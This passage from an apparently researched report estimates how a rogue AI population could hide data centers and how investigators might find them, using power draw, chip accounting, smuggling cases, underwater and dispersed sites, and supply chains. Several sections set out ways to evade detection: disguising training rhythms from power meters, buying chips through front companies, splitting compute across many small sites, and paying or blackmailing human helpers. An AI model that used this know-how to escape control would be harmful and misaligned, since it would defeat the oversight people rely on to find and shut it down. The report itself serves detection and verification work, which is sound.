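### Power from the site's own generators

A site that generates its own electricity leaves no record with the electricity company. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hiding this way relatively easy at any scale, and note that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make on-site generation look normal.

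"At any scale" seems too strong, because the fuel has to be delivered. The table is based on the assumptions that a diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour and a large road tanker carries about 32,000 liters.

| Facility power | What a utility would see if the site used the grid | Diesel needed if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | One of millions of mid-size customers | 650 liters a day, or a small delivery each week |
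| 1 MW | A load like a hospital's or a cold store's | 6,500 liters a day, or a tanker every five days |
| 10 MW | A large customer, much like a factory or a cryptocurrency mine | 65,000 liters a day, or two tankers |
| 100 MW | One of its largest customers | 650,000 liters a day, or 20 tankers |

A site running 10,000 copies would need about 2.7 MW on the earlier assumptions, or a tanker of fuel every two days. A farm or a construction company might plausibly receive that much fuel for a season, but a year of such deliveries to a warehouse would be hard to explain.

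Generators also add heat and exhaust. At 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, the fuel contains about 2.7 times as much energy as the electricity it produces. All of that energy ends up as heat, so a 10 MW site would give off about 27 MW, making it easier to find by the thermal methods described earlier. A gas pipeline would replace the tankers, but the gas company would then have records of the customer. Solar panels need no fuel but take up space. If panels are rated at 200 watts per square meter and average 20% of that output, a constant 100 kW needs 2,500 square meters of panels, plus batteries for the night. A 10 MW site would need 25 hectares.

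### What illegal cryptocurrency mines can show

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest real equivalent of a hidden data center. They are rooms full of computers that run day and night, and their operators try to hide them from the authorities. But the way utilities find them may not work on a rogue AI population.

Many illegal cryptocurrency mines steal their electricity. A utility can detect this by comparing the electricity it sends down a local line with the total on its customers' meters. A 100 kW mine that bypassed its meter would leave 2,400 kilowatt-hours a day unexplained. A rogue AI population with money could pay for its power and leave no such gap, so a utility's success in catching thieves is weak evidence that it would notice such a customer.

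Counts of raided mines are also limited because they include only the mines that somebody found. They can show how long those mines ran before the raid, but not how many others are still running.

Even legal cryptocurrency mines are easier to count when they are big. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The sites average 75 MW each, so the count probably leaves out most small mines.

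### Detecting training from a power meter

More detailed measurements of a site's power use can sometimes reveal what its chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a way to use a single meter on the whole site to tell whether it is training a model.

When many chips train a model together, they all compute at the same time and then exchange their updates. Their power draw falls by about 30% during each exchange, and the whole cycle takes about a second. Thousands of chips do this in step, so the rhythm should show up in the site's power draw. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, inference has no such shared rhythm because the mix of requests that a server handles keeps changing.

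The training rhythm also drifts, since every step has to wait for the slowest chip. A detector that looks for one fixed frequency can therefore lose the signal. Kimpson and colleagues use a method that physicists developed for sonar and for gravitational-wave searches. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly 23 frequencies stand out in each frame. It then looks for the path from frame to frame that follows a strong frequency without jumping around too much:

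score = (total contrast along the path − total size of the jumps) / number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a frequency's power to the median for that frame. Each jump to a neighboring frequency lowers the score by one point. In one example, an inference workload scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated sites where one big job used 90% of the AI workload's peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) jobs shared the rest. They compared 200 five-minute recordings in which the big job was training with 200 in which it was running inference. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of the inference recordings, the method detected all the training runs whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those that drifted most. A simpler test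 that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the steady runs and 23% of those that drifted moderately.

A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into a single test with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole run.

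They also tried eight ways an operator might disguise training. Only large variations in the amount of work per step hid more than a quarter of the windows. The table compares two versions of that method with the next most effective disguise, random pauses between steps.

| Disguise | Five-minute windows hidden | Cost to the operator | Runs caught within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pauses | 24% | 159% more time | Not tested |
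| Varied work, first version | 55% | 267% more computing | All |
| Varied work, second version | 73% | 93% more computing | 87% |

The figures for computing power come from training a model with only 30 million parameters, so they may be different for large models. The second version is the better disguise, but an operator would need nearly twice the computing power for a 13% chance of staying hidden for a day.

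A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in the power draw without slowing the training, and some sites may install one anyway to protect the grid. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest putting another meter on the battery, or between the battery and the chips, where the rhythm would still be visible.

The biggest weakness is that all the power data are simulated. The training simulation relies on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Some inference, such as processing large batches of requests together, may be more regular than they assume, which would raise the false-alarm rate. A chip's own power management can also produce a rhythm, which they measured at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second on one A100.

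### Why it would miss a population that only runs models

This method would mostly miss a rogue AI population that only ran existing models, as would the workload classifiers that cloud providers could use. An alarm would be likely only if the population trained a successor or fine-tuned its models on a large scale.

Investigators would also need to know where the site was before they could install the meter. The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%. Utilities commonly record a customer's electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour. A 15-minute reading averages over about 900 training cycles, which wipes out the rhythm.

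The method could be more useful in a known data center where a rogue population had rented or hijacked chips, but only if those chips drew a large enough share of the power. Kimpson and colleagues found that it still detected training jobs that used as little as 20% of the AI workload's power. In a data center with 100,000 similar chips, a tenant with 1,600 of them would account for under 2% of that power. Meters on individual racks would help, since that tenant might fill whole racks.

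Measurements closer to the chip are more precise. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But anyone who can attach a probe inside a server can probably also find out what the server is running.

### Counting the chips that have owners

Investigators can also start from the number of chips that exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, not individual chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly a quarter of the world total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of that total.

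Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, which can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for. It works because so few companies make AI chips that outsiders can estimate total production.

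Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips from sales revenue, companies' capital spending and analysts' reports. It does not follow individual chips by serial number, so "traced" overstates how exact the accounting is. For instance, Nvidia has said that its biggest four or five customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them.

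Errors in this accounting can be as large as the number of chips left unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the researchers found they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated both that category and the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be unaccounted for. "Other" also includes many ordinary companies, such as Tesla, so chips in that category are not necessarily hidden.

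The limit is also far above what a rogue AI population would need. A million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,000 MW at Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio and could run over 6 million copies, assuming 50 per server as before. Running 10,000 copies would take 1,600 chips, or 0.16% of that million. The accounting can therefore rule out a hidden cluster of 5 million H100-equivalents but would not help find one of 5,000.

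The limit will probably rise as the world's stock of chips grows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, the chips it makes with Google. If 5% of the stock stays unaccounted for, the missing amount would rise from 1 million to 3 million as the stock grew from 20 million to 60 million.

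Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal who is using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as the cloud company's. If a rogue AI population rented or hijacked a million of Microsoft's chips, those chips would still be counted as Microsoft's. The count also leaves out gaming cards.

### Chip smuggling

Chip smuggling shows that people can move large quantities of AI chips without the authorities noticing in time. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

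The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000.

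The first result depends heavily on the assumption that about 25% of smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI based this figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The true rate for small shipments could easily be outside either range, because two large cases account for about 90% of the alleged total.

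In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case is proven, and the missing Megaspeed chips may not have gone to China.

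Inspections don't always stop smuggling. One broker, who calls himself William, arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, so large that Nvidia staff had to visit the site to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled. Its list also includes a college student with six chips.

Sellers of restricted chips inside China make little effort to hide. CNAS (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for such chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities some sellers gave implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

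Trade statistics can also hint at smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling, although the two countries could also have classified some goods differently. C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade and company data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including direct purchases by universities.

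Buyers can also mislead chip factories about who they are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

A rogue AI population would need far fewer chips than these smugglers moved. The $48 million worth of chips needed for 10,000 copies is about a fiftieth of the value in the Supermicro case. It also wouldn't have to get them into China, because a front company could buy them openly in a country where they are legal. Customs officers would then have no illegal shipment to discover.

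In other ways, smugglers have an easier job than a rogue AI population would. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so smugglers can advertise and resell them openly once they arrive. They also have thousands of human buyers who know how to install servers. A rogue AI population would need people to install its servers too, though those people might not know whom they were working for.

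Investigators often discover smuggling long after the chips have moved. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals, which is one reason it assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades. Late discovery helps punish smugglers, but a rogue AI population might have been running on the chips for a year by then. Investigators could still start their search at the delivery address.

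### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make chips easier to track after they are sold. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to be law. In *Chip Wall*, a law review note from April, Shao (2026) treats it as proposed legislation, and a June news story, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, still calls it a bill. It may have advanced since June.

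PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a bill that would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips before companies could export them, starting 180 days after the bill became law. The Commerce Department would also have a year to study further measures, such as protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is running. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips.

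One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if a server in Frankfurt sends a message and gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip could delay its answer to seem farther away, but it could not answer early enough to seem closer, so a chip in Shanghai couldn't pass for one in Frankfurt. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary supporting the bill, reports that this method has been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s.

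Scher and Thiergart see the chip's private key as the main weakness. The chip uses this key to prove its identity, so anyone who extracted the key could have a different device near Frankfurt answer in the chip's place.

The chip industry is divided over the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia and AMD, argues that rushing to require unproven features would damage trust in American chips. Nvidia has nevertheless developed technology that could meet some of the requirements. Critics also worry about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids them, but the passage it quotes shows only that the bill doesn't require them.

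Even if the bill passed, it would do little to expose a rogue AI population. A location check can show that a chip is in Germany, as it should be, but not who controls it, so a front company with a German address would pass. The rule applies to exports, so it would probably not cover chips that stay in the United States. The millions of chips already sold might not support the check either. The check would help most after a theft, when investigators know which chips are missing and could look for any that were still connected.

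### Transformers, turbines and cooling plant

The heavier equipment is more conspicuous than the chips. A 100 MW site needs high-voltage transformers, which can weigh over 100 metric tons each. Manufacturers usually build them to order, often with long waits, and moving one by road can require a special permit. Large gas turbines come from a few manufacturers, who would know the buyer and normally help install them. A searcher who obtained these companies' order books could list most of the new sites of this size, including those not yet under construction.

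Smaller sites can use much more common equipment. A 10 MW site could run on several transformers of the kind that supply shopping centers. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the manufacturer Vertiv sells a complete 0.1 MW data center in a container. Vertiv would know that it had sold a data center, but the sale would be legal and one of many.

Searchers could learn more by comparing orders for different kinds of equipment. A cold store buys transformers and large chillers but has no use for 200 AI servers. A cryptocurrency mine buys transformers and computers, but the computers are specialized mining machines. If one company, or several companies with the same delivery address, bought AI servers, transformers and generators without any apparent business that needed them, inspectors would have a good reason to visit. No seller could discover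 this alone, because each sees only its own orders. A tax or customs authority could, if it had the records and somebody asked it to compare them.

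## Disguised, buried, underwater and dispersed data centers

The searches described so far work best on a recognizable data center at a single site. An owner could instead put the computers in an ordinary industrial building, bury them, place them on the seabed, or divide them among many small sites. Each option removes some signatures but leaves or adds others.

| Form | What it removes | What it leaves or adds | Main cost |
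|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industrial building | A recognizable exterior | Power draw, heat, a cover business that has to make sense | Low, if a suitable building exists |
| Underground site | Most of what is visible from above | Power draw, entrances, outlets for heat, excavated rock | Digging, unless there is already a mine |
| Underwater site | The building and, in moving water, nearly all surface heat | A hum, a power cable to shore, work by ships and shipyards | Specialized construction and very difficult repairs |
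| Many small sites | The large load and the large cooling plant | Many more leases, deliveries and repair visits | Slower training and more people involved |

### Industrial buildings and mines

An ordinary industrial building is probably the easiest disguise, because trucks and workers attract no attention there. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Some new chips need liquid cooling, which might look unusual, but Scher and Thiergart expect a state could hide that fairly easily, and other new chips are air-cooled.

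A working data center may be an even better disguise than a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data centers' power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but a web-hosting company would still have a good explanation for its chillers, generators and steady load, so inspectors would have to look at the servers themselves.

Disguises can become less convincing over time. Neighbors may wonder why a supposed cold store never receives food, and a tax office may question why a supposed factory has a large electricity bill and no sales.

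An underground data center is hidden from view but still has to get rid of its heat, and rock conducts heat poorly. If the walls of a granite cavern are 30 °C warmer than the surrounding rock, each square meter of wall absorbs only about 8 watts after a year. A 10 MW site would need over a million square meters of wall to lose its heat that way, so in practice it has to send warm air or water to the surface. The outlets are much smaller than a data center's roof, but they are warm all year.

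Digging also leaves traces. A hall with 2,000 square meters of floor and a 5-meter ceiling requires removing 10,000 cubic meters of rock. Rock takes up roughly 50% more space once broken, so this would fill about 1,000 trucks carrying 15 cubic meters each. Using an old mine would avoid most of this digging. Geophysical sensors, which measure things like ground vibrations, might help find a buried site, but Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment can suppress the signals, and they do not estimate how small a site the sensors could find.

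### Underwater data centers

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and use them to train a frontier model. This is the most detailed public study of any of these options, although they consider underwater data centers the least practical one.

Underwater data centers exist, but they are far smaller than the 150 to 200 MW cluster that Teague and colleagues imagine. Microsoft kept a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial sites. One of them, near Shanghai, is not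 fully submerged and was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026. The imagined cluster would consist of 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, and no one has verifiably run that much power in one pod.

To estimate how much such a cluster would warm the sea, they treat the current as a stream that carries the heat away:

warming = heat / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing)

They use the case that is easiest to detect: the full 200 MW, a cluster only 100 meters wide, and heat that mixes through only 10 meters of water. Seawater takes about 4 million joules to warm one cubic meter by 1 °C. At a current of 0.17 meters per second, the result is:

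200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3 °C

The temperature of the sea surface naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in calmer ocean basins, so a satellite would probably not detect the warming. Coastal currents are usually well above 0.17 meters per second, according to Teague and colleagues, and at 0.5 meters per second the warming would be only 0.1 °C.

The temperature rise is much larger in still water. In a lake where the wind moves the water at 0.005 meters per second, they calculate that a 150 MW cluster 300 meters wide would warm the water by about 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer, when only the top 10 meters mix. Lakes and sheltered inlets are therefore poor hiding places, even though covert construction might seem easiest there.

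A cluster might be detectable even if it warmed the water by less than the 0.3 °C threshold. Natural variation hides a small warm patch in a single image, but it averages out over hundreds of images, while a cluster would warm the same area every day. Tides would blur the patch by moving the warm water. Still, the calculation is stronger evidence against easy detection than against detection by a patient search of a suspected stretch of coast.

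Sound travels farther than heat. The transformers in the pods hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which means 100 or 120 cycles per second. Teague and colleagues estimate the noise of the whole cluster at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, measured at 1 meter, and the faintest hum a sensor could pick out at about 75 decibels. They assume the sound weakens by:

loss in decibels = 15 × log₁₀(distance in meters)

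The hum would therefore fall to the 75-decibel limit between 3 and 60 kilometers away. The formula understates losses in shallow water, so they estimate roughly 5 to 20 kilometers.

Searchers could not identify the cluster from its hum alone, because ships, pumping stations and offshore platforms hum at the same frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine, at about 156 decibels, is louder than the estimate for the entire cluster. Searchers would probably need an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm the source. The cluster would cover only 1.7 to 9 hectares, so the vehicle could survey it in a modest number of passes once they knew where to look.

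Teague and colleagues think the cluster would be most exposed while its owner was building and servicing it. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find those that stop broadcasting. The pressure vessels would come from an estimated 20 to 30 shipyards, which satellites can also watch.

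Servicing an underwater data center is a problem because large training runs break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every 30 minutes. A technician on land can reseat a cable or clean a connector, but under water somebody has to raise the pod, or the owner has to install enough spare equipment to work around each fault.

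For these reasons, Teague and colleagues rank underground sites and disguised industrial buildings as easier options than underwater ones. Technicians can walk into both. An industrial building receives its equipment in ordinary shipments, and an owner can pass off underground construction as mining or civil engineering. They concede that sites on land may be easier to detect once they are running, but expect the difficulty of hiding marine construction to outweigh this. The ranking is plausible, but it is a judgment, because they calculated heat and sound only for the underwater case.

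A rogue AI population that only ran existing models would have less trouble with repairs. When a server fails, only the copies on it stop, so the owner can leave it broken, as Microsoft did off Orkney. One company, Subsea Cloud, advertises a container-sized pod of about 1 MW, which could run roughly 6,000 copies on the earlier assumptions. But Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that any of its pods are operating. A pod also depends on a cable that comes ashore in some government's jurisdiction, and whoever finds the cable can switch off the pod.

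Permits are another obstacle. When the start-up NetworkOcean announced that it would submerge a test capsule in San Francisco Bay for an hour, two California agencies pointed out that it lacked the required permits.

### Many small sites

Dispersal is only a small disadvantage if the copies work separately. A server that holds a whole model can run it without other servers, and the text that copies exchange takes up very little bandwidth, as with divided rentals.

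Training is much harder to disperse because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), ordinary training of a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by making exchanges rarer. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a number of steps. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved:

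shared change = sum of all sites' changes / number of sites

Every site updates its copy using this average, and the process repeats. With 500 steps between exchanges, traffic falls 500-fold, and DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss in quality.

Later tests suggest a less favorable trade-off. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), eight workers with slow internet links kept their chips busy only 36% of the time when they exchanged updates every 100 steps. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2.

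Model quality also falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect on quality as dividing the computing power by 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. The same rule gives a factor of about 2.5 for 100 sites, so 10,000 chips spread across them would train a model about as well as 4,000 in one place. Both estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond eight sites.

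*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind with available results. Volunteers trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, with up to 20 groups of chips contributing at a time. Most groups had eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The groups alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which dates from 2023.

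The connections may have been faster than the paper implies. Each group sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes, at 14 bits each, or about 2 GB per exchange, but it also had to download about 37 GB of changes from the other 19 groups. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, this would take 10 minutes, not 70 seconds. Perhaps the limit applied to each chip, in which case a group needed about 4 gigabits per second. Either way, each group would download about 2.5 terabytes a day, which is far more noticeable than the traffic between copies that only exchange text.

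Other recent work makes it easier to train a model across dispersed devices. In *Agora* (2026), each device holds only part of the model, so it needs less memory, and the training loss stayed close to that of a centralized run even when devices dropped out. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), a method that splits long texts among several chips ran more than 20 times slower over a 300-megabit link than over a data center network. Compressing the traffic recovered much of the speed without making the model worse, although the model had only 800 million parameters.

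Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a way to keep training when sites fail. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, without waiting for the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, the share of time spent on useful work was 40% with a single group and 86% with 16 groups. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. Google designed the method for broken hardware, but it would work just as well when police unplug a site. Investigators would then gain the most by finding the central program.

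A population could also improve an existing model through reinforcement learning, which is easier to disperse. Scattered copies of the model attempt tasks and send the results to a smaller group of chips, which uses them to update the weights. Epoch AI describes one such run, INTELLECT-2, in which over 800 machines contributed and the machines attempting tasks used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. So most of the hardware could sit at small sites.

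Training runs conducted over the internet have not come close to the scale of frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest models of the time, and the Covenant run falls in the same range. The computing power used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubted that internet runs would catch up this decade, mainly because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. A rogue AI population would have the same difficulty unless it could steal chips.

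*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers to look for traffic that resembles distributed training, though it warns that competent adversaries might evade the traffic searches. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips could run models but not take part in a larger training run. A rogue AI population that wanted only to run copies could still do so under that limit.

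### An example with 100 sites

Suppose a rogue AI population divides 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 62,500 copies, among 100 sites. Suppose also, as in the table, that each small site gets separate deliveries of servers, cooling equipment and electrical equipment.

| | One site with 10,000 | 100 sites with 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Power per site | 10 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Servers per site | 1,250 | 12 or 13 |
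| Leases, electricity accounts and internet contracts | 3 | 300 |
| Deliveries | Dozens, to one address | At least 300, to 100 addresses |
| Repairs | Staff on site | About 580 visits a year |

The table's number of repair visits is based on Meta's rate of interruptions, at which 10,000 chips would have about 1,700 a year. Restarting the software solves many of these, so the table assumes that a third need a visit, or about six a year per site. The true number could be much lower, because running separate copies is less demanding than training, and the population could leave broken servers unrepaired. One or two full-time technicians might manage the visits if the sites were close together.

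Dispersal shrinks each site from a size that satellites can usually find to one that looks like millions of others. But it also gives 100 landlords a reason to visit. Many small premises also lack 100 kilowatts of spare power, so the population would often have to ask a utility for a bigger connection.

As with many small rentals, having more sites makes it more likely that somebody finds at least one. If each of 100 sites had a 1% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being found would be about 63%. But discoveries are unlikely to be independent, because the sites might share a supplier, a technician or a source of payment, and one raid could lead investigators to dozens of others.

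A strict treaty would push a violator toward even smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models a developer that keeps every site to 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the most restrictive proposal it cites. At that size, the same 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 625 sites.

### How two covert nuclear sites came to light

Nobody has publicly exposed a large covert AI data center, so the nearest comparison may be secret nuclear sites. Searchers found one of the two sites below early and the other late.

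Iran built the Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, more than two years before enrichment began there. Time magazine reported that the CIA had noticed unusual activity at the mountain in 2006, and that its suspicions grew when Iran moved in an anti-aircraft battery to protect the site.

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, was nearly complete when Israel bombed it in September 2007. US officials said the following April that construction had begun in 2001 and that Syria had added walls and a false roof to disguise the building's shape. Analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was until they obtained photographs taken inside. Syria denied it was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it very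 likely was.

Iran's Fordow enrichment plant was discovered even though it was buried, while a fairly simple disguise protected Syria's Al Kibar reactor for about six years. Two cases can't show which method works better, and the comparison leaves out any sites that nobody has found. A rogue AI's data center would also be harder to identify than a reactor, because a photograph of server racks would not show that a rogue AI was using them.

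### What a state has and a rogue AI lacks

Iran and Syria had advantages that a rogue AI population would lack. They controlled the airspace and the utilities, and they could close the roads around a site, arrest anyone who came too close and refuse to let inspectors in. States can also provide their own power discreetly. Scher and Thiergart note, for example, that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

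Unlike a state hiding data centers on its own territory, a rogue AI population would have to hide among people who could call the police. In most countries, police who suspected a warehouse could get a warrant, and the utility would give them the building's meter readings. Teague and colleagues expect that a foreign navy looking for underwater data centers would have to place its sensors inside the hostile state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. A government looking for a rogue AI off its own coast could place sensors anywhere in its own waters.

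One disadvantage for states is that a secret project may need hundreds of engineers who know what they are building. A rogue AI population could do its own planning and would need people mainly for physical work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the success of whistleblower programs depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A rogue AI population might have fewer accomplices, but it could not appeal to their patriotism or threaten them with prison. It could pay or blackmail them, though a government could offer them a reward and immunity.

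Most of a rogue AI's helpers might not know whom they were working for. They would then be unable to report it, but they would also have no reason to keep quiet. An electrician who thought he had wired a warehouse for a cryptocurrency company would probably tell an investigator the address, the size of the connection and who had paid him.

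## Factories, contractors and the supply of new hardware

Small, scattered sites might stay hidden for years, but their chips wear out, and a population that wants to grow needs more chips. It could run on its existing chips for a while. After that, it would need its own chip plant or an existing plant whose operators did not know who their customer was.

### Following one chip back to the quartz mine

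TSMC makes the H100's processor in factories known as fabs. A fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) shows a 165-ton EUV machine at an Intel plant. Three companies make the H100's high-bandwidth memory. The last major step is packaging, in which TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin slab of silicon. TSMC calls its method CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

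The materials come from more suppliers, but still fairly few. Five companies make most of the world's silicon wafers, the disks on which fabs print chips. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply much of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that the United States and its allies control many other little-known inputs.

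The table's last column gives the share of each product that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

| Step | Suppliers | Share used for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% of world capacity | About 12% |
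| EUV machines | ASML | No estimate |
| Silicon wafers | Five main companies | No estimate |

An unusual order would be easiest to notice at the packaging and memory steps. A new customer for CoWoS packaging would stand out because there are very few others, and they already want to buy more than they can get. Advanced processors have many more buyers, since most go into phones and other products, so a new customer would be harder to spot there. Memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI, so a secret source of processors alone would not be much use.

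China has partly worked around these suppliers. Huawei's AI chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. Huawei, a large company with government support, took years to get that far.

A rogue AI population might need only a few dozen wafers, but nobody can build a fab small enough to make only that many. If one wafer yields 50 working H100 processors, the 1,600 chips that 10,000 copies need would take 32 wafers, about one in 100,000 of the advanced wafers the world makes in a year. An EUV machine that handles 160 wafers an hour could expose all 32 wafers 20 times each in four hours. But making a processor takes over a thousand steps on hundreds of specialized machines, and a fab needs nearly all of those machines whether it makes 32 wafers or 300,000.

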